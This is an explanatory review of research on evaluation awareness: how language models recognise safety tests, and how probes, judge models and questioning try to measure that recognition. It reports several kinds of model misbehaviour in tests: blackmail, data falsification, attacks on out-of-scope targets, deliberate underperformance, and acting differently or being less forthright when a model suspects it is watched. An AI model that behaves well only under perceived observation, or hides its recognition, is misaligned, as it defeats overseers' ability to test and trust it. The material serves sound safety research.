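# Measuring a language model's internal belief that it is being evaluated

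## What is being measured and why it matters for safety tests

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Developers test models before release to predict how they will behave afterwards, and the prediction can fail if a model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers try to measure this recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about a test, reading its internal activations, or asking it directly. These measures often disagree, and it isn't clear that any of them captures what the model believes about its situation.

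In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast language model, but withheld the full results of one suite of safety tests. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model, explains why. The suite puts a model into many similar variants of three exotic stories, which give it the chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, apart from a handful of edge cases in which it may have misunderstood the scenario, but in many runs of all three stories it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Because the variants are so similar, Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the other runs as tests too, without mentioning it. The company therefore did not trust the good score as a guide to how the model would act in a real situation of that kind, although it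 would have treated a bad score as a warning.

The same problem affected Anthropic's main audit, in which a second model plays the users and tools that Haiku 4.5 deals with. Haiku 4.5 clearly remarked on being tested in 9% of 830 transcripts, more than three times the rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, even though a filter had already removed some of the less plausible set-ups. Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that the model was hiding urgent problems. Its reasons came largely from outside these tests: an internal examination of the sibling model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5's good record in real use, and Haiku 4.5's more limited abilities.

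The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) reports results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, up from the rates a year earlier. Given those rates and a testing window of three days, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

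### Traces, activations and scores

Here, a test is any run that a developer or outside evaluator sets up to learn about a model. Deployment is real use, where somebody wants the work done and the model's actions have real effects. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because developers also monitor deployed models and build tests from records of real work.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through a task before they answer. A remark in the trace or the answer that the situation is or may be a test counts as stated recognition (papers call this "verbalized evaluation awareness"). Unstated recognition is recognition that the model does not put into words. Thousands of traces are too many to read by hand, so researchers use a judge model, a second language model with instructions for marking them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian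 and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a judge that scores each output from 0 (no awareness) through 1 (weak or ambiguous) and 2 (explicit) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy). The judge was told to pick the lower category when in doubt. Another team could reasonably have told it to pick the higher one, and so reported a higher rate of awareness from the same traces.

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, typically thousands of them. A linear probe is another list of the same length, called a direction. Researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products to get a single score. If they chose the direction well, the score is higher for prompts that resemble tests than for prompts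 that resemble real use.

Papers usually report the AUROC of such a score, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not supply the cut-off a researcher needs to label individual cases. For example, a measure that gave every real conversation 0.60 and every test 0.61 would have an AUROC of 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 would label every conversation a test.

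### Four things that come apart

Suppose an evaluator builds a simulated company inbox, plants an email that reveals an executive's affair, and lets a model with access to the inbox learn that this executive is about to shut it down. The evaluator knows for certain that this is a test. How recognisable the test is depends on whether the names, dates and coincidences in the material would give it away to an informed reader. The model's belief in this particular run about whether it is being tested is a separate matter, and so is what it writes about the situation.

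Researchers often use one of these as a proxy for the next, but each proxy can fail. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a scenario about collusion between AI agents in which the model correctly suspected a trick. Its reasons included that it was working autonomously and could edit configuration files, both of which are fairly common in real use of Claude. A model that reasons this way will sometimes mistake a real job for a test. Belief also varies within a test suite. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that recognition differs from prompt to prompt, so a useful measure has to label each case, not just the model.

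According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), there is as yet no reliable one-to-one mapping between a model's internal representation of its situation, what it says about that situation and what it then does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently. A model can therefore know that it is being tested and behave exactly as it would have anyway, and its recognition spoils the test only if it changes the model's behaviour.

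### The quantity a safety test is after

Let B be the model's belief in a given case, with B = 1 if it believes it is in a test and B = 0 if it believes it is deployed. "Belief" here means whatever state of the model would make its behavior depend on whether the situation is real, and need not imply anything about experience. Researchers can't observe B, so they use a probe, a judge model or a questionnaire to assign a label L, with L = 1 for "believes test" and L = 0 for "believes deployment".

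Let Y = 1 if the model misbehaves, and let D be the range of tasks that deployment could bring, dangerous opportunities included. The target is then

R₀ = the average, over tasks x drawn from D, of the probability that Y = 1 in task x if B = 0.

The "if" is a counterfactual. It asks what the model would do in each task under perceived deployment, including the tasks in which it would in fact have recognised a test. A test suite reports something else. Write q for the share of its runs in which the model believes it is deployed, r₀ for the misbehaviour rate in those runs, and r₁ for the rate in the rest. The headline rate is

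m = (1 − q) · r₁ + q · r₀.

Since r₁ cannot be negative, r₀ can be at most m/q. If a suite finds misbehaviour in 0.2% of runs and the model took 5% of them for real, the rate in those runs could be as high as 4%. If it took none of them for real, the score puts no limit on r₀ at all. (Even a known r₀ stands in for R₀ only when the unrecognised cases resemble deployment in the ways that matter.)

r₁ may not always be the lower of the two, because a model might misbehave more when it believes it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, which OpenAI also reports, raise this possibility. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. It also often considered in its reasoning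 that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. The institute did not yet know whether this was the case. In an undated post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI says that a model's recognition of a test may lead testers to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in production.

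Crossing the true setting with the belief state gives four kinds of case.

| | B = 1: believes it is in a test | B = 0: believes it is deployed |
|---|---|---|
| **True setting: test** | Recognised tests. Contrived high-stakes suites mostly fill this cell. | Tests taken for real. Common for plain tasks, perhaps absent for the dangerous ones. |
| **True setting: real use** | Real work mistaken for a test. Uncommon in the traffic studied so far. | Real work taken as real. Plentiful, but dangerous opportunities seldom arise. |

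R₀ concerns the right-hand column. Its cases, those under perceived deployment, are the missing stratum, which test data may contain rarely or never. Records of real use contain plenty of perceived deployment, but very few of them involve a chance to blackmail an executive, and developers do not want to wait for such a case to occur.

For some risks the gap may be permanent. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes several sources of recognition and notes that the task itself can be one. Many of the risks that evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes work for which probably nobody uses these models yet. A well-informed model given such work has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the files and tools are. The data then lack overlap, the statistical requirement that every relevant kind of case occur under both belief states. For each relevant task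 x, the probability that B = 0 must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Where it is 0, more runs of the same scenario only add to the top-left cell.

Present evidence suggests that the bottom-left cell is small. OpenAI used real internal coding sessions from several models as its baseline, and 0.76% of those trajectories contained stated recognition. The true share could be higher, because this figure covers only what the models wrote down. Cases in this cell can still cause harm. The UK institute notes that in past security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they took out-of-scope actions. Such harm is a real deployment risk that R₀ excludes by definition.

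### Silence, indifference and partial belief

The easiest way to look for cases with B = 0 is to take the transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test. Anthropic picked case studies for a later set of audits in roughly this way, and described the step as "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized one, or it may have no view, which is different from believing that the situation is real.

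In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) searched conversations from real use for reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that went beyond the task's own scenario. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the setting was deployment. As far as their reasoning traces show, then, deployed models rarely consider whether they are being evaluated.

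For ordinary tasks this may not matter much. A model that fixes a spreadsheet without thinking about tests probably fixes customers' spreadsheets the same way. The planted email is different because the scene raises the question of whether it is a test, and a model with no view at step three may well have one by step thirty. A tester who counts indifference as B = 0 assumes that the model would act the same way after considering the question and concluding that the executive was real.

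Belief can also come in degrees. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) has models assign a probability that a given transcript comes from an evaluation. The models judge a finished transcript rather than their own present situation, but the same format could be used for both. Two models might both put the chance of a test at 70%, which gives B = 1 under any cut-off below 70%, and still act in opposite ways. One might be cautious because of the remaining 30%, while the other might treat the 70% as permission to be less cautious.

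It's not always clear what the belief is about, either. In a test for political flattery, Sonnet 4.5 told the simulated user that it thought the user was testing it. Anthropic points out that the model often said this without identifying a formal safety evaluation, and that one might say the same to a difficult person. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a harder case in OpenAI's o3, which used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably in its traces and sometimes switched between stated beliefs. They found it difficult to tell whether o3 thought it was in an alignment evaluation at all. Treating B as two-valued is therefore a simplification that may fit some models poorly.

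### Disposition or conduct in recognised tests

The distinction matters most when a developer wants to know whether safety training has worked. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs on the suite that Anthropic distrusted for Haiku 4.5, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Training may have changed what the models are disposed to do, but it may also have taught them how to act in scenarios that resemble the test.

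*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of the same work, gives reasons to take the second possibility seriously. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the suite. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training of this kind cut misbehaviour on the three test stories from 22% to 15% when the examples only showed an assistant refusing to misbehave, and to about 3% when they also showed good ethical reasoning. This training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user about the user's own dilemma, matched the improvement on the stories and produced better results on the audits.

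This is good evidence that a model's score on a test suite can improve without a matching change in its general behavior. It doesn't show that the score improved because the model recognized the test. Training on narrow examples can produce narrow habits even in a model that doesn't recognize it is being tested, and these experiments did not measure whether the models believed they were being tested.

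The formula for m shows how recognition could produce the same pattern. As an invented example, suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises (r₁ = 0) and misbehaves in 20% of the cases it takes for real (r₀ = 20%). If it takes half the suite for real, the measured misbehaviour rate is 10%. If training then makes it better at spotting tests, so that it takes only 5% of the suite for real, the measured rate falls to 1%, even though the model behaves as it did before under either belief. There is some reason to think training can have this effect. Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.5's habit of calling out tests came from expanding its safety training to cover behaviours similar to those being tested.

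A developer would have to compare r₀ before and after training, on the same tasks, to tell the two explanations apart. Held-out audits help against narrow learning, but they are also tests, and a model may recognise them. Even a low r₀ would not rule out a problem that Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise, which is that a model can believe it is deployed and also believe that somebody is monitoring it. If its good behaviour depends on the second belief, that behaviour will not last where the model thinks nobody is watching, for instance where it concludes that nobody keeps the logs.

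## Linear probes for test recognition in open-weight models

Asking a model "Does this look like a test?" puts the idea of a test into the prompt, so the question may create the recognition it is supposed to detect. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by reading the model's activations instead. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

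### From prompt pairs to a score

A contrastive probe starts from pairs of texts that ideally differ only in the property a researcher wants to detect. The set that worked best for Nguyen and colleagues had 203 entries. In a typical pair, the user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated and offers the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The assistant answers A in one copy and B in the other. The researchers supplied both answers, so the pair doesn't show what the model would have said. They ran both copies through the model and saved every layer's activations at the answer letter. Each letter was the "test" answer half the time, so that differences between the letters themselves would cancel out.

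For a given layer and n pairs, the probe direction is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

v = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ(test) − aᵢ(deployment)),  v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Here aᵢ is the list of activations at the answer letter in pair i, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A new prompt x has no answer letter, so its score is an average over all T of its tokens:

s(x) = (1/T) · Σ aₜ(x) · v̂

Suppose a layer had only two activations per token. Two pairs give (5, 2) and (7, 4) for the test answers, and (1, 1) and (3, −1) for the deployment answers. The means are (6, 3) and (2, 0), so v = (4, 3), its length is 5, and v̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The first test answer scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 and the second scores 8.0, while the deployment answers score 1.4 and 1.8. A natural threshold is 4.1, halfway between the two groups' average scores. A new prompt with average activations (4, 1) scores 3.8 and gets the label L = 0.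 It would get L = 1 with a threshold of 3, which separates the original four answers just as well.

Nguyen and colleagues built directions from six sets of pairs at all 80 layers, which made 480 probes. They chose among them with "stages oversight", a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. This part has 400 prompts, half labelled as tests and half as deployment. For each set of pairs, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on these prompts. They then used the same prompts to pick the threshold that maximised Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). They measured sensitivity and specificity against the dataset's labels, because nobody knew what the model believed about each prompt.

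### What the Llama probe picked up

The probe built from the yes-or-no pairs did best at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.816. A probe built from part of the "stages oversight" prompts themselves reached 0.829, but the yes-or-no probe worked better on other datasets, so the researchers used it from then on. They compared it with three controls. Ranking the prompts by length gave 0.584, ranking them by their number of special characters gave 0.598, and a random direction at the same layer, with matching statistics, gave 0.517.

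These controls show that the probe was not just measuring length or punctuation, but they do not establish that it had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness, as Nguyen and colleagues conclude. Another of their six sets asks whether plain factual statements are true. Nothing in it concerns tests, yet the best direction from it still reached 0.795. In the published example from the yes-or-no set, "Yes" is the answer that means "test". The winning direction may therefore partly encode agreement or truth, which may happen to separate the two groups of prompts.

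The researchers then applied the probe to four collections of deception tests. It labelled as test-like 100% of the prompts about an insider-trading scenario, 94.2% of those telling the model to hide its abilities, 80.6% of a set of role-plays, and 37% of a set of short prompts in which an AI has a reason to lie. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the last figure is lower because those prompts are concise and describe more realistic situations. They take the overall results as a sign that existing deception tests look artificial to models.

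Their own inspection of individual prompts gives some reason for caution. Requests from the deployment datasets to find the least common values in a list of numbers scored as tests, apparently because they resemble maths benchmarks. Scripted conversations in which the assistant deceives someone also tended to score as more test-like than honest versions, although both were equally artificial.

This probe counts low scores as test-like, although its direction runs from "deployment" to "test" and one would expect test prompts to score high. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, gives a reason to distrust the sign of the score. The method builds the direction at the answer letter but scores a prompt by averaging over all its tokens, and the two may not align. Manek therefore uses the AUROC only to measure how well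 the two groups separate, and does not interpret which group scores higher.

### Does the signal grow with model size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same pairs and the same 400 prompts to models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report 15 models from four families but name ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. They took each model's best layer and plotted the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 against model size. The distance grew with size. They describe the trend as a power law, c · N^α for a model with N parameters, that could forecast the awareness of larger models.

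The evidence for a law is thin. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent α, no measure of fit and no prediction for a model held out of the fit. A power law could hold only over a limited range anyway, since the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5. Taking the distance also discards the sign, so a probe that ranks every prompt backwards counts as fully "aware". And larger models usually have more layers, which gives the best layer more chances to do well by luck. (Chaudhary and colleagues tuned a threshold on these prompts too, but that does no harm to the scaling claim, which rests on AUROC alone.)

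Results also depend on the choice of models and prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen 2.5 family out of their main analysis, citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. The family's scores did not rise with model size. They also found that GPT-OSS-20B had a substantially higher peak score under its default chat template (the fixed text that wraps a user's message) than under two alternatives.

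Manek re-examined the excluded family using the same method on more model sizes. In Qwen 2.5, the peak AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. With 200 prompts of each kind, chance alone moves an AUROC by roughly 0.03, so the fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts, but the checks could not rule out a general familiarity with writing about AI tests.

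*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran such probes on about three dozen model variants, again on "stages oversight" prompts. Qwen3 scored slightly lower at 14 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct had the highest AUROC, 0.860. A Llama 3.2 model of that size also scored highest in Manek's study, with 0.873, but when Manek asked it to classify the same prompts, only 51% of its valid answers were right. These AUROCs plausibly depend heavily on how each model represents these particular prompts, since it seems unlikely that one of the smallest models is the most aware of being tested.

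Wu and Wei (2026) tested a scaling law for probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They built six datasets of paired examples that share nearly all their wording and trained probes on 20 models with up to a million labels each. They then fitted the error, 1 − AUROC, on the smaller models of each family and predicted the error for the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The error fell at different rates in different families. On one task, each doubling of model size multiplied it by between 0.76 and 0.93, depending on the family. Test recognition was not among the six tasks, so it does not yet have a scaling law tested this well.

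### Benchmark format and the true setting

All these results depend on what the labels "test" and "deployment" mean, and none of the labels shows whether the model took a prompt for a test. In the yes-or-no pairs, the researchers wrote the answer that serves as the label. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts stating that the model is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Elsewhere, researchers labeled prompts by origin, counting benchmark questions as tests and chat logs as deployment.

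Another problem with labels based on origin is that a probe may separate benchmark questions from user chats by layout alone. Benchmark questions often have numbered options and a fixed layout, while people chatting with an assistant seldom write that way.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying format and setting independently. The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and real user prompts of matched length. Another model then rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions, which changed their format but not their origin. For the fourth combination, a test in conversational form, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that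 the probes labelled as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Label by origin | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe could identify a prompt's format almost perfectly but could hardly identify its setting. It almost never classified user prompts as tests when they were rewritten in formal academic language without a benchmark layout, so tone was not the cause.

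Devbunova reads the last column as evidence that a probe can learn the setting once format stops being a shortcut. That is possible, but the probe may instead have learned to recognise the individual sources, including the habits of the model that did the rewriting. It labelled all the opening lines of dialogues as tests, although they contain little to indicate that they came from one. It also labelled every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, so it had not learned to identify tests in general. This result alone doesn't show that the probe was wrong, because those benchmarks consist largely of plain harmful requests, which a model might well take for real.

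Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, changed the format in the opposite direction. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each of 371 role-play tests in seven more natural ways, then kept the version that Nguyen and colleagues' released probe scored as most like deployment. The share of prompts that the probe labelled as deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, although every prompt was still part of a test. Random changes to the sentences left the share at 15.1%.

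The researchers selected the rewrites by their scores, which guaranteed some increase in those scores. The rewriting could also change the task. One original casts the model as an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while in the rewritten version a user asks for advice on doing so. The probe's score may reflect that change rather than any increase in realism.

Nayan and colleagues found signs that probes detect more than format. On Devbunova's four-part dataset, mean-difference probes for ten Gemma models still reached moderate AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, though the doubts about the sources apply here too. The researchers also used logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's direction to fit labelled examples, on "stages oversight" prompts. For one Gemma model, this probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on altered versions of held-out prompts, while a mean-difference probe stayed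 near chance. They take the higher score to mean that the model's internal distinction survives changes of format. But the test altered every prompt by adding a fixed passage before or after it, so any stylistic differences between the two groups remained.

### Control tasks and what they miss

Concern about what probes learn is older than research on test recognition. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked on probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They worried that a flexible probe could learn almost any labelling, whether or not the model's activations represented it. Their remedy was a control task, in which every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. Only the probe itself can learn such labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting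 measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control rewards pure memorisation and resembles no natural task, because it always gives a word like "love" the same label, whereas in real language the word can be a noun or a verb.

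A mean-difference probe has little capacity to memorise, particularly when researchers build it on one dataset and score it on another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) recommends shuffled-label and random-direction controls for such probes, and compares the real result with both the average and the spread of each control. This is stricter than using a single random direction because it shows how often an arbitrary direction would do as well by luck.

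None of these controls would detect the format problem. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to format as well as their link to setting, so a probe that detects only layout would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, and would appear highly selective. Detecting the problem requires data like Devbunova's, in which format and setting vary separately.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In experiments with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover properties that were irrelevant to the model's task, even one distributed as random noise. It is uncertain whether Llama uses the direction that Nguyen and colleagues found. They instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe direction to its activations recovered less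 than 5% of the loss, while a sentence telling the model that it was deployed and need not fear a shutdown recovered 83%. The researchers suspect that the model does not rely on this direction when it underperforms. It had been told to underperform, so it did not need to work out whether it was in a test.

Nayan and colleagues had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding a direction at three layers at once. The model's ability to tell test transcripts from real ones fell from an AUROC of 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random direction had almost no effect. This suggests that the model uses something along the direction when asked to classify transcripts, but doesn't show whether it uses the same thing when it isn't asked.

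### From a ranking to a label

To label individual cases, a researcher needs a threshold that works on those cases. In the two-activation example, suppose that longer prompts add (3, 1) to every activation. All four scores rise by 3, to 8.2 and 11.0 for the tests and 4.4 and 4.8 for deployment. Both tests still rank above both deployment cases, but all four scores now exceed the old threshold of 4.1, so the probe labels everything a test. Nguyen and colleagues applied the threshold from "stages oversight" to all their other datasets, including transcripts much longer than the prompts they had tuned it on. A similar shift could explain some of the differences between their deception datasets.

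Heidari and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on two benchmarks and a collection of real user prompts would carry over to a third benchmark, MASK, and further user prompts. Accuracy broadly followed the AUROC. For Nemotron3-49B, however, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. The direction still separated benchmark prompts from user prompts but ranked them in the wrong order, so the threshold did worse than guessing on MASK.

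A probe's score is not a probability. Xiong and colleagues used a threshold of 0.103 with Nguyen and colleagues' probe, but a score of 0.103 does not mean a 10.3% chance that the prompt is a test. To convert scores into probabilities, a researcher has to know how common each score is among tests and among real prompts, and how common tests are overall. Suppose a score is three times as common among tests as among real prompts. If half of all prompts are tests, as in "stages oversight", a prompt with that score has a 75% chance of being a test. If one prompt in a hundred is a test, the chance falls to about 3%, even though the probe's AUROC is the same.

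Even a well-calibrated probability of this kind would describe where a prompt came from rather than what the model believed about it. To check a probe against B, researchers need a label for what the model registered in each case. So far, they have obtained such labels mainly by training a model to contain a known signal.

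## What models say unprompted and what they answer when asked

Outside testers of commercial models can seldom read activations, but they can read what a model writes and ask it questions. These two methods gave opposite results for two successive Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on simulated work at an AI company. Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models about single interactions, Opus 4.5 recognised an evaluation 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time.

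Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 is good at telling evaluations from real use but "not consistently forthright" about it. That may be right, and Anthropic also had evidence from its own investigations, which included readings of the model's activations. But the institute's percentages alone can't establish that conclusion, because asking a model whether it is being tested can prompt a judgement it would not otherwise have made, and a model can mention a test without believing it is in one.

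### The simulated company

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes the institute's method and covers earlier models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The model under test works as a research assistant inside an AI company and gets a task that it could quietly do badly. The researchers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the assistant itself was the model under study, and whether it worked alone or with a user. In one combination, the assistant works alone to generate training data meant to reduce its own self-preserving behaviour.

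Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and made up the tools' replies, using an open-source testing program called Petri. To make the setting more convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message format of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, after intercepting the requests it sends to the company's servers. Every model they compared mentioned being tested less often in this version than in standard Petri. As far as the institute could tell, none of the four models in the study sabotaged the research.

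### Counting remarks with a judge model

A judge model scanned the transcripts for remarks about testing, and people then reviewed the ones it flagged. This review removes false alarms but can't recover remarks the judge missed.

The count depends heavily on the judge's instructions, or rubric. The institute counted any mention that the model might be in a test or that someone might be trying to manipulate it through social engineering, even if the mention was hypothetical or uncertain. A model that briefly wonders whether it is in a test and then drops the idea therefore counts the same as one that is sure. The institute reports that models often mention the possibility and later reason confidently as if the situation were real, so some of the cases with L = 1 may well have B = 0.

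Other rubrics are narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking test with a vulnerable server planted as bait near the authorised target. The judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was given background on the test and told that general awareness of an evaluation or a grader did not by itself count as awareness of the bait. That rule makes sense if the test is meant to show whether Astra left the server alone because it recognised the bait. However, a remark the institute would have counted might not count here.

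A researcher must also decide which parts of a run to count. In Petri, the model running the test can rewind a conversation and try another approach, which it often does after the tested model refuses or voices suspicion, so one run can have several branches. Suppose a run has four branches and the tested model mentions a test in the first two. The run scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if any branch counts, and 0.5 as an average over branches. The institute reports all three measures because they can differ in this way. Counting only the last branch tends to give a low figure, since the model running the test often rewinds when it notices suspicion. Rewinding may also favor branches with suspicion that this model fails to notice, though the institute expects this effect to be minor at present.

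Rates per turn and rates per conversation also can't be compared directly. OpenAI's rate of about 0.03% for real ChatGPT use was a share of turns. If every conversation had 20 turns, that rate could mean that 0.6% of conversations contained one remark each, or that 0.03% contained a remark at every turn.

Published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much these choices can matter. The institute's case study gives 26.5% without a reasoning trace and 36.3% with one, but its later results for Opus 4.6 put Sonnet 4.5 at 11.4%. Anthropic's audit put the figure at about 13%, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. A uniformly stricter count can't easily explain the gap between the institute's two reports, because Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests about twice as often as the Opus 4.5 preview in the case study, while the two models are almost level in the later results,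 at 11.4% and 11.0%. The mix of scenarios, the rubric or the model version may also have changed. The fall from 11.0% to 2.3% is more trustworthy than any comparison between reports because both figures come from the same set of results.

The results also depend on how much of the model's text the judge is given. The case study found no stated recognition in GPT-5, but the institute had no access to the model's reasoning traces, and GPT-5 writes little outside them while using tools. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. Apollo used different tests and counted something broader, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Apollo had also revised its earlier analysis of GPT-5 with improved prompts, so even one team's rubric for one model may change.

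### What a question measures

The institute asked its questions in two ways. In a pairwise comparison, the model reads two transcripts in random order and picks the one it considers more likely to come from an evaluation. In post-hoc questioning, the researchers load one transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, then add a message asking whether it was an evaluation. In both cases, the model gives a short explanation before it answers.

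Both methods test a model's ability to classify. The wording of the post-hoc questions came from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of that ability. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half came from tests and half from real use, and they were also split evenly between plain chat and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. Nine leading models classified every transcript under five wordings of the question, and two people did the same for comparison.

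On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on agentic transcripts, where humans scored 0.996. Chat transcripts were harder, with the best models scoring between 0.71 and 0.77 and humans scoring 0.81. The models' explanations mentioned formatting, artificial-looking web pages and the "flags" hidden in hacking exercises for players to find, and some named the benchmark.

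Two of the findings limit what we can infer about B from a model's answer. All the models called transcripts tests more often than they should have, and newer models were no better. Some also treated the question as a clue, reasoning that anyone who asks whether this is a test is probably running one. Such an answer reflects the model's view after the question, but the behaviour a safety test is meant to explain came before it.

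The case study also drew on the institute's records of its own staff using Claude Code. The institute summarised those real tasks and ran them again through the simulation. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulated versions from the originals, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify, and the models often cited the high stakes of the work as their reason. So flaws in the simulation may contribute little to a good score on those scenarios.

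Recognising its own style of work may also have helped an Opus model in these comparisons, because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself.

### How much of the rise is better detection?

The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% mixes how well a model can tell tests from real use with how ready it is to answer "evaluation". A model that always gave that answer would recognise 100% of tests. Separating the two requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real conversations that the model also calls evaluations. The institute's results for Opus 4.6 don't include it.

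The pairwise comparison avoids this problem because one of the two transcripts is always real, so suspecting everything doesn't help. Opus 4.5 was right 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, a much smaller improvement.

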